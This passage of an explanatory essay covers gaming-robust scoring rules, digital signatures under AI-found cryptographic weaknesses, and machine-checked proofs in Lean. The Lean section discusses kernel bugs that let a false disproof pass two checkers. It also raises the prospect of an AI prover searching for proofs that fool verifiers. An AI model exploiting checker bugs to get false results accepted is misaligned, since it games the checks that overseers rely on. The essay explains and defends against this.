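| Actual, rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent. Switching from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one would raise a lender's error by only 9.3 per cent, although the uncertainty is wide (roughly 1 to 18 per cent). Secrecy worked fairly well during the experiment because participants who knew only which trait the app was meant to detect changed the relevant behaviours in the wrong direction more often than in the right one. When they could see the rule, they got the direction right about three quarters of the time.

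Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence, so even without gaming, a rule based on it would have had an error only about 1 per cent smaller than that of paying everyone the average. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much harm gaming does than of how well such scores work.

Many companies instead retrain their rules as behaviour changes. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, and the rules never stabilised. Each new rule moved weight away from the behaviour people had just gamed, so people gamed another, and the next rule moved the weight back. After 1,000 rounds, the squared error was still above 1,000, compared with about 7 for the robust rule.

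### Why a designer should under-use good data

In Spence's model, gaming need not destroy information, because more able workers always find education easier. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study cases where the ability to game varies separately from the quality the designer cares about. A high score can then mean high quality or skill at gaming, and the designer cannot tell which. Stronger incentives make this worse, because gaming accounts for more of the differences between scores.

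Suppose that the designer multiplies the observed behaviour by a weight *β* and corrects for the average amount of gaming. Let *k* be the spread in gaming at a weight of 1, relative to the spread in true quality. If gaming ability and quality are unrelated, the error, as a share of what it would be if the designer ignored the data, is

(1 − *β*)² + *k*²*β*⁴.

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences. The second rises steeply with *β* because a higher *β* makes people game more and also multiplies the effect of that gaming.

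With *k* = 1, a designer who expects no gaming chooses a weight of 1 and gets an error of 1, no better than ignoring the data. If the designer retrains until the weight fits the behaviour it produces, the weight settles at 0.68 and the error falls to 0.32. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, with an error of 0.29. A small cut from 0.68 reduces gaming but barely worsens the fit, because 0.68 already fits best. Most of the improvement comes from allowing for gaming at all, and deliberately under-using the data adds a little more.

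For a behaviour that is ten times harder to shift (*k* = 0.1), the best weight is 0.98. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should therefore rely more on the length of someone's credit history, if that is harder to manipulate, and less on how much of their credit limit they use.

The designer also has to keep the rule fixed. Once the weight is 0.59, people game less, and the new data would justify a weight of 0.74, but raising it would bring the gaming back. A lender with many competitors may be unable to keep the lower weight, because rivals who use the data fully will judge today's applicants more accurately.

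### Tests that allow some falsification

When the only choices are to approve or reject, the best test may even rely on some people faking their results. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models an agent who can secretly alter a test's input, at a cost that rises with the size of the change.

Suppose a product's true quality lies between −10 and 10, and a regulator wants to approve every product at 0 or above. Approval is worth 100 to the manufacturer, and inflating the measured quality costs 20 a point. If the pass mark is 0, manufacturers of products between −5 and 0 will fake a pass. If the regulator raises the pass mark to 5, faking a pass costs more than 100 for any product below 0, so those manufacturers won't do it. Manufacturers of products between 0 and 5 will still inflate their results to pass, so the regulator approves exactly the products it wants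 to, even though many of the measurements are false.

If inflating quality costs only 6 a point, even a pass mark of 10 is too low, because the maker of a product at −2 can reach it for 72. Perez-Richet and Skreta solve this by approving some bad products at random, so that their makers have no reason to cheat. A product honestly measured at −2 gets a 28 per cent chance of approval, worth 28, the same as its maker would have left after paying 72 to fake a pass. At this cost, good products always pass. If faking becomes even cheaper, the regulator has to reject some good products too.

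The regulator can do better if it can see how much faking there is, because it can then devalue a result as faking spreads. Suppose a middle grade covers 60 good products and 40 bad ones from one manufacturer, and the regulator approves the grade as long as most of the products in it are good. If the manufacturer fakes another 30 bad products into the grade, only 60 out of 130 are good, so the regulator rejects them all and the manufacturer loses the 100 approvals it would have had. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that a test with several grades can use this threat to deter faking, and that when faking is free, only this threat makes the test informative.

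The threat is weaker when many people fake a signal independently. On Freelancer.com, a worker who sent an AI-written letter gained from it, but the resulting loss of trust in letters hurt everyone.

### Estimating the cost of gaming in advance

The Kenyan rule depends on estimates of what it costs to change each behaviour, but the estimates don't have to be exact. In a simulation from the earlier version of the paper, doubling the estimated costs and ignoring links between behaviours raised the robust rule's squared error from about 2 to 11, compared with nearly 4,000 for an ordinary rule.

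Asking people to estimate the costs of manipulation is cheaper than running an experiment, but less reliable. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and staff at the Nairobi research centre, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The correlation between the costs implied by their answers and the measured costs was only 0.30. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, estimate that a rule based on the survey answers would still achieve about four fifths of the improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

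Even with the measured costs, the model did not predict behaviour very well. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rule, but the actual error was $4.64. One possible reason is that the model treats sending more texts and sending fewer as equally easy, whereas participants responded less to penalties than to rewards. The model erred on the safe side by predicting more gaming than took place.

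The opposite error, underestimating how easy gaming is, would be much more harmful, and new technology makes it likely. The estimates describe how hard gaming was for people who typed texts by hand over a few weeks, and the method assumes that this difficulty stays the same. Björkegren and colleagues mention that a service for sending automatic messages could change it. Frankel and Kartik's formula gives an idea of the damage if a designer sets the weight for *k* = 1 and gaming then becomes easier.

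| Spread in gaming, *k* | Best weight | Error with the best weight | Error if the weight stays at 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1,210 |

If manipulation becomes ten times easier, the old rule is 12 times worse than ignoring the data. A designer who notices in time can avoid this by lowering the weight on the data, but then learns very little from it. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight approaches zero as manipulation becomes easier without limit.

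Equal access to the new technology would help in principle, because *k* depends on how much gaming differs between people. If an AI agent raised everyone's count by the same 1,000 texts, the lender could subtract 1,000. In practice, some people would have better agents than others or be more willing to use them. Many behaviours also have a maximum, such as keeping a battery full at all times, and once everyone reaches it the lender can no longer use that behaviour to tell them apart.

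Researchers could catch some of these changes by remeasuring every few months how hard each behaviour is to fake, but only if people respond to the trial payments as they would to the real prize. Most participants in Nairobi had little reason to hold back, since they could win only a week's reward. An optimiser that expected a large loan later could ignore an offer of 12 shillings a call to make calls look hard to fake, so that they received a high weight in the final rule.

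## Digital signatures and the hardness of mathematical problems

A service that sends texts automatically could have quickly undermined the Kenyan scoring rule. Digital signatures depend on the computational hardness of certain mathematical problems, which such tools barely affect.

A signer first runs a program that generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. To sign a document, the signer uses a program that combines it with the private key to produce the signature, a string of bits. Anyone who has the document, the signature and the public key can then check the signature. Changing a single comma in the document makes the check fail, so a forger can't move a signature from one document to another.

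The holder of a private key can sign with very little computation, but forging a signature takes anyone else far more than any fake is worth. Lachmann and colleagues' toy model of animal signals has the same structure, because only false claims carry a penalty, and it is ruinous. The method for checking a signature can also be completely public, whereas central banks have to keep some features of their banknotes secret.

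### What counts as a forgery

Cryptographers use a demanding definition of security, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest developed in the 1980s. The attacker knows the public key and can ask the signer to sign any messages. The attacker succeeds by producing a valid signature on any other message, even a meaningless one. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of success.

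The definition assumes that the attacker can get signatures on messages of their choice, because many real signers sign what strangers send them. A certificate authority, for example, signs statements about which public key belongs to which website, and does so for any customer who controls a site.

Designers commonly aim for a scheme that takes at least 2^128 operations to break. A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need about 10^13 years, or several hundred times the age of the universe. Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second on a phone.

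Faster hardware closes this gap slowly. If the computer doubled in speed every year, it would take 43 years to become fast enough to finish the job in one year, and designers could restore the original gap by adding 43 bits of difficulty. A better method of forging signatures is much more dangerous, because if somebody found one that took 2^64 operations, the same computer could finish in 18 seconds at its original speed.

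### Lamport's one-time signature

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described one of the simplest signature schemes in 1979. It needs only a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. Computing the hash of a number is quick, but for a good hash function, nobody knows a much better way to recover the number from its hash than guessing.

To sign a three-bit message, the signer picks six random numbers, two for each bit, and publishes their hashes as the public key. For each bit, the signer then reveals the number that corresponds to that bit's value. The table uses small numbers for readability, but real ones have 256 bits.

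| Position | Secret number for 0 | Secret number for 1 | Revealed to sign 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 482 | 915 | 915 |
| Second bit | 377 | 604 | 377 |
| Third bit | 158 | 739 | 739 |

The receiver hashes 915, 377 and 739 and compares the results with the published hashes. A forger who wants to change the message to 111 needs the number 604, but has only its hash.

Each key is safe for only one message. Signing 010 as well would reveal the other three numbers, and anyone could then sign any message. In practice, a signer hashes a long document to a 256-bit digest and signs that, using 256 pairs of numbers. After two signatures, a forger typically knows both numbers at about 128 positions and needs a new document whose digest matches the earlier ones at the other 128. Finding one takes about 2^128 attempts. A third signature reduces this to about 2^64 and a fourth to 2^32, which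 an ordinary laptop can manage.

The signature is also large, at 8,192 bytes, and the public key is twice that size. Ralph Merkle later showed how to combine many one-time keys under a single short public key, and modern hash-based signatures build on this idea.

### What a security proof assumes

Lamport's scheme also shows how a typical security proof works. Suppose a program could forge these signatures when given one genuine signature. Someone who wanted to reverse a particular hash could put it at a random one of the 512 places in a public key and generate the other 511 hashes normally. They would have to give the program one genuine signature, and half the time they could do so without knowing the number that produces the target hash. The forged message must differ from the signed one in at least one of 256 bits, so the forgery would then have at least a 1 in 256 chance of revealing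 that number. The program would therefore reverse the hash about once in 512 attempts, so forging can't be more than about 512 times easier than reversing a hash.

Cryptographers call this argument a reduction. Hurst (2026) notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that many public-key schemes have such proofs, but that whether the underlying problem is hard is still an open question. Nobody has proved that any hash function is hard to reverse, or that factoring large numbers is hard.

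A proof that forgery is infeasible would also show that P does not equal NP, settling the most famous open question in computer science. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P contains those it can also solve quickly. Checking a signature is quick, so if P equalled NP, there would be a reasonably fast way to forge one.

Confidence in digital signatures depends on many capable people having tried and failed to solve the underlying mathematical problems. The figure of 2^128 operations is only an upper limit on the computation needed to forge one. In late 2026, AI systems began to test such limits.

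### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The first major assumption to be disproved was about logic puzzles. In the 3-SAT problem, a formula contains many clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three conditions holds, such as "*x* is true" or "*y* is false". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Trying every possibility for *n* variables takes 2^*n* steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a 1985 algorithm that multiplies the work by only about 1.62 for each extra variable. For 100 variables, that is about 10^21 steps instead of 10^30, but the growth is still exponential.

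In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for the problem 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. Computer scientists used the hypothesis to derive the difficulty of many other problems.

OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving aside less important factors, OpenAI's algorithm takes 2 to the power of a constant times

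*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

As *n* grows, this exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*, but it shrinks extremely slowly as a fraction of *n*. With a constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is still 97 per cent of *n* for a million variables and 66 per cent for 2^100 variables.

The actual algorithm is even less practical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with the parameters given, the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only around 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store an input large enough for the new method to save time.

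The refutation also leaves P versus NP open. Fortnow points out that the algorithm does not solve other famous hard problems any faster, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Results derived from the hypothesis may still be true, but they have lost that justification.

No signature became easier to forge in practice, but the refutation does weaken the argument that a problem is hard because people have long failed to find a fast solution. Specialists had worked with the hypothesis for 27 years before it was refuted, and others simplified the result within weeks. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but credit themselves with the main ideas. The refutation has led to slightly faster attacks, at least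 for very large inputs, on some of the lattice problems that newer signatures rely on.

### A quantum attack on lattices

A large quantum computer could break the most widely used signatures, which rely on factoring or elliptic curves. The US standards body NIST has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements, most of them based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and finding the point closest to a given position is hard with only an awkward description of the grid. The standard signature scheme ML-DSA uses module lattices, which consist of several blocks whose algebraic structure makes signing faster.

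In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Until then, the best practical attacks had essentially ignored the structure and treated these lattices as no easier than unstructured ones (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

The computation the new algorithm needs grows much more slowly with the size *n* of each block. For a fixed number of blocks, the exponent in that amount grows roughly with (log *n*)² instead of with *n*. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 doubles the old exponent but raises the new one by only about 27 per cent.

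At the sizes in use, however, the old attacks still need far less computation. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest standard versions, on assumptions that favour the attacker. The reviewers expect improvements soon but don't know whether these will ever make the attack practical.

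In base 2, (log *n*)² is 64 for a block size of 256, so an attack that takes 2^1000 operations corresponds to a multiplier of nearly 16 in the exponent. By this rough calculation, somebody would have to cut the multiplier to 2 to bring the attack down to 2^128 operations, and the actual multiplier is well above 16.

Anthropic also reported finding no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice schemes. The reviewers regard this as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers fewer openings. The evidence counts against module lattices, however. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is somewhat less confident over the long run in the mathematics of the two main lattice standards.

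### The weaknesses announced in December

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had independently discovered flaws in cryptography now used online. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery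 new and valid.

Outsiders have tried to work out from the NSA's wording which algorithms are affected. The advisory told operators to look for several older methods, including elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. That list implicitly covers P-256, one of the most common curves. In elliptic-curve signatures, the private key is a number and the public key is a point on a curve, and the hard problem is computing the number from the point. P-256 uses 256-bit numbers, and the best published attack takes about 2^128 operations.

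Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The advisory does not list RSA, an older scheme based on factoring, and accepts P-384 as a stopgap, which suggests a problem specific to the smaller curves. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be an urgent threat without a machine to run it on. Hurst is less confident about what the list implies, because the NSA's guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys in 2025, so the advisory would probably have mentioned them with or without a new attack. Neither the NSA nor the two companies have confirmed either reading.

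Later events favour Valsorda's reading, though not decisively. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports that Google did not explain why it had singled out that curve. Google may partly be following the NSA, since it recommends that authorities comply with the NSA guidance that Hurst mentions. Schneier (2026) reports in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that an unnamed source told him P-256 was broken, but he warns that cryptographers call a scheme broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can exploit the weakness.

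Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a new method cut the operations needed for elliptic-curve attacks by a factor of 2^40. Forging a P-256 signature would then take 2^88 operations, or about ten years on the computer from the earlier example. A government with ten such computers could do it in one year, but most criminals could not do it at all. Forging a P-384 signature, which now takes about 2^192 operations, would still take more than 10^20 years on one such computer.

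If P-256 signatures do become forgeable, the damage will depend on who used the curve. A browser trusts a website's key because an authority signed it, and trusts that authority because a root authority signed its key. Someone who could forge a root's signature could impersonate any website. Hurst (2026) estimates in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired web certificates depends on an authority with a P-256 key. Outside the web, Hurst (2026) found in *Where else does P-256 live?* that 16 of the 19 roots for signed caller ID in the United States and 21 of the 24 unexpired roots for mobile driving licences use P-256.

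### Larger keys, double signatures and replaceable schemes

The simplest response to a partial weakness is a larger key. Valsorda accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys, or P-384, for signatures that can't move to ML-DSA yet. Larger keys don't help for long against a method that needs only slightly more computation as keys grow, which is why no practical elliptic curve would be safe from a large quantum computer. They should help against the new lattice attack, because the stronger versions of ML-DSA use more blocks instead of bigger ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends the highest security level that each application can support.

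Another response is to sign each document twice, with schemes based on different mathematical problems, and accept it only if both signatures are valid. If each scheme has a 10 per cent chance of failing within a decade and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. The chance is higher if one discovery could defeat both. Valsorda recommends that new keys for the remote-login program OpenSSH combine ML-DSA, which is lattice-based, with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If his suspicion about such curves is right, ML-DSA already provides most of the protection.

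Hash-based signatures are a third possibility. NIST's standard version, SLH-DSA, relies only on a hash function, which has much less algebraic structure to exploit than an elliptic curve or a module lattice. But some hash functions have also been broken, including MD5 and SHA-1, which were once standard. SLH-DSA signatures are also long.

| Scheme | Hard problem | Signature size | Status in December 2026 |
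|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | Suspected of being weaker than expected |
| P-384 | Elliptic curves | 96 bytes | Accepted as a stopgap |
| RSA, 3,072-bit key | Factoring | 384 bytes | Accepted as a stopgap |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | Module lattices | 2,420 bytes | Best new attack far above 2^1000 operations |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | Hash functions | 7,856 bytes | Unaffected by the December findings |

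According to Otto, the NSA's advisory gives the ability to replace a scheme the same importance as its strength. Replacement is often slow. Hurst recalls that US agencies had until December 2009 to start signing the records that translate their web addresses, and that some federal domains still don't, nearly 17 years later. Phone carriers can now get caller ID certificates with P-384 keys, but these are no use until every carrier can check the new signatures.

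Receivers must also stop accepting the old scheme before a better one can prevent forgery. Until then, a forger will use whichever is weaker, just as counterfeiters could keep making round pound coins until shops stopped taking them. Signatures are therefore harder to migrate than encryption, since two parties can protect a conversation by upgrading their own software.

Breaking a signature scheme also casts doubt on old documents. New methods, which tend to expose forged paintings, help people forge signatures. Someone who learns to forge P-256 signatures in 2030 could sign a contract and date it 2020, and it would look exactly like a genuine one. Archives can guard against this by having an independent party record the hashes of their signed documents, with the date, before the scheme fails.

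### How much a failed attack proves

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Schneier was at first surprised that the NSA wanted people to move to newer schemes, because cryptographers have studied these less, so AI might be more likely to find flaws in them. Valsorda drew some comfort from the lattice papers because they show that AI companies are examining the new standards and had found nothing worse than what the papers report.

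The more likely an attack was to find a flaw if one existed, the more reassurance its failure provides. Suppose experts give a scheme a 10 per cent chance of having a serious flaw, and an AI search then finds nothing. The table shows the remaining chance of a flaw in this case and when experts start at 20 per cent.

| Chance that the search would find an existing flaw | Remaining chance, starting from 10% | Remaining chance, starting from 20% |
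|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 2.4% |

The second starting point, 20 per cent, matters because AI has just found weaknesses in mathematics that people had trusted for years. Suppose this leads experts to double their estimate of the chance that any given scheme is flawed, from 10 to 20 per cent. If a scheme then survives a search that had an even chance of finding a flaw if one existed, the estimate for that scheme falls to 11 per cent, slightly worse than the original 10. The scheme would still be a better choice than an untested one, which would remain at 20 per cent.

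Outsiders can only do this calculation if they know how hard the companies looked. The review group asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic's lattice papers partly meet this request by reporting failures as well as successes. The December statement rules out an effect of these particular findings on NIST's new standards, but does not describe how thoroughly either company tried to break them. When a company says nothing about a scheme, it may not have tested it, or it may be keeping a flaw secret.

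Secrecy gives defenders some time, though perhaps not much. Schneier reports that OpenAI told its researchers to stop working on cryptography, and he expects this to help for only a few months, until freely available models catch up. Researchers would also need to repeat the tests with each new generation of models. A scheme that survives a well-documented AI attack seems more trustworthy than untested rivals, but this evidence will go out of date faster than evidence from decades of failed human attacks used to.

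### What a valid signature leaves open

If the scheme is sound, a valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this string of bits. But a forger may be able to get the key without solving the underlying mathematical problem. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, describes a certificate authority that generated its keys so badly that one private key was the number 4. If a key has only eight bits, a forger has to try at most 256 possibilities, however strong the elliptic curve is.

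A forger can sometimes get a valid signature without the key. Several camera makers now build a private key into their cameras, which sign each photograph as they take it so that an editor can check that nobody has altered the file since. Nikon introduced this feature for its Z6III in 2025. Within weeks, a photographer showed that a software flaw let the camera put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service that September and withdrew all the certificates it had issued. The fault was in the binding, the link between a piece of evidence and the fact it is meant to show, and not in the cryptography or the secrecy of the key. Similarly, Waterlow's presses put genuine engraving on notes that the Bank of Portugal had never ordered.

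The withdrawal also prevented honest photographers from using those certificates to show that their pictures were authentic. Nikon had little choice, because the signatures on false and real pictures were equally valid.

A signature from a camera without such flaws would still be evidence only of what reached the sensor. It would not show whether somebody staged the scene or whether the caption is true, just as a signed approval does not show that the signer read the proposal. An editor who receives a signed photograph of a flood still has to compare it with other pictures, weather records or eyewitness accounts.

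## Proofs that a weaker checker can verify

A valid digital signature exists for every message, and a forger only lacks the computing power to find it. Mathematical proofs offer stronger protection because a false statement has no valid proof, as long as the rules of logic are consistent. Anyone who can check a proof can therefore trust one from a prover far more capable than themselves. The most striking example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026.

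Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). If the hypothesis is true, all the function's non-trivial zeros have a real part of 1/2, which gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it without a paper. It consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at 100 a day would take almost seven years.

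### How a small program checks a long proof

Each small step in a formal proof applies a fixed rule. For example, two rules define addition, where S(*n*) means the number after *n*: *x* + 0 = *x*, and *x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*). These rules are enough to prove that 2 + 2 = 4.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) | Second rule, because 2 is S(1) |
| S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) | Second rule, because 1 is S(0) |
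| S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) | First rule |
| S(S(2)) = 4 | 3 is S(2) and 4 is S(3) |

A program can confirm each line by comparing symbols. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, has more rules than this but works similarly. The checker doesn't need to work out why a step is useful or what comes next, which is the part that takes mathematical ability. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the statement is correct, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains. So the prover's honesty doesn't matter either.

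### One day of checking

On 21 November the volunteers who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They used four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

The first test is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the statement. It was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof. It is only a line or two long: if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

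The other tests were whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these programs, nanoda, took 28 minutes and another, con-leche, took just over three, both on large multi-processor machines.

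The checkers read an inert export, a file that lists the steps of the proof but can't run as a program, because code from an untrusted prover could attack the computer that checks it. When Buzzard was checking Anthropic's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines, he similarly isolated the code from the rest of his machine. He ran out of memory, and Anthropic gave him access to a larger computer. A suspicious checker would not want to rely on the prover's computer, for the same reason that Waterlow should not have relied on Marang's letters. For the Riemann hypothesis, people at several institutions repeated the checks on their own machines.

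On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted it. The theorems are the same and include a more general version of the hypothesis.

Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof works. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, leaves thirteen intermediate claims unproved. But people can rely on the result before anyone explains it. At about the same time, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis in ordinary mathematical prose. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Finding none would have been weaker evidence than a formal check,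 because readers can miss errors.

### A false disproof that passed two checkers

A formal proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted the disproof.

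De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated programming mistakes. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and the old version of nanoda failed to reject a certain kind of invalid expression. The false proof put such an expression in the unchecked part. Another user soon reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. De Moura, who is Lean's chief architect, and his colleagues released a fix within an hour of that user's report.

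The logician Lawrence Paulson wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared the second checker to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. He prefers systems with fewer rules in the kernel, which leave less room for mistakes. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used a specialised AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that a second checker, nanoda, caught all of them. So a second checker does help, but a capable attacker can look for one proof that fools both.

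Lean's developers responded by verifying the checkers themselves. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote under close human supervision. It comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked that proof. A fault in the compiler could also still cause errors, so the developers translated con-leche into a second programming language, where the same fault is unlikely to occur. Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

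The danger is so far mostly hypothetical. As of *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### Questioning a prover of unlimited power

Lean's checkers have to process the whole proof. In an interactive proof, the verifier instead asks the prover a series of random questions, and can confirm a claim with far less work than reading a full proof. The prover may have unlimited computing power.

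The best-known method is the sum-check protocol, which *State of the Art Report* (2023) credits to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. It verifies the sum of a polynomial over every combination of zeros and ones. Take

*g*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *x*²*y* + *yz* + 2*xz*.

Its values over the eight combinations sum to 8. The verifier could compute this sum alone, but each extra variable doubles the number of terms.

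The prover and verifier keep only the remainder after dividing by 101, so every number lies between 0 and 100. The prover adds up *g* over *y* and *z*, leaving *x* open, and sends the result, 2*x*² + 4*x* + 1. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, as claimed. The verifier then picks a random number for *x*, say 10, where the polynomial equals 241, which leaves a remainder of 39. The prover must now show that *g* adds up to 39 when *x* is 10, which is a smaller problem of the same kind.

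| Round | Prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 | Their sum | Verifier's random choice | Claim for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*x*² + 4*x* + 1 | 1 and 7 | 8 | *x* = 10 | 39 |
| 2 | 100*y* + 20 | 20 and 19 | 39 | *y* = 7 | 13 |
| 3 | 27*z* + 94 | 94 and 20 | 13 | *z* = 50 | 30 |

Finally, the verifier calculates *g*(10, 7, 50) directly. It is 2,050, which leaves 30, so the verifier accepts.

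Suppose the prover falsely claims a total of 9. The true first polynomial would fail the check, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 2*x*² + 5*x* + 1. Two different quadratics can agree at no more than two points, and these two agree only at 0. At *x* = 10 the false one gives 49 instead of 39, so the prover has another false claim to defend. Unless the verifier happens to pick a number at which a false polynomial agrees with the true one, the prover's claims remain false until the last step, where the verifier detects the error by doing its own calculation.

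In general, the chance that a false claim gets through is at most

*vd* / |F|,

where *v* is the number of variables, *d* the highest power of any one variable, and |F| the size of the number system, called a finite field. Here the limit is 3 × 2 / 101, or about 6 per cent. With 20 variables, a highest power of 3 and a field of about 2^61 elements, it is 60 / 2^61, or about 1 in 38 quadrillion. The full sum then has more than a million terms, but the verifier receives only 20 short polynomials and calculates *g* once. Going from 20 to 40 variables would make the sum a million times longer and only double the number of rounds.

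This guarantee holds even if a dishonest prover has a faster computer or a better algorithm, because the prover must commit to a polynomial before the verifier picks a number at random, and two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points. It therefore requires no assumption about computational hardness.

The verifier's choices must therefore be unpredictable. A prover that knew the first number would be 10 could send 2*x*² + 89*x* + 60. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, and at 10 it equals 39, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly from then on without being caught. The verifier must also reject polynomials whose degree is too high, as *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) notes. Without that limit, a false polynomial could match the true one at 100 of the 101 numbers. Many practical systems generate the random choices with a hash function so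 the two sides don't have to exchange messages, which makes security depend on computational hardness again.

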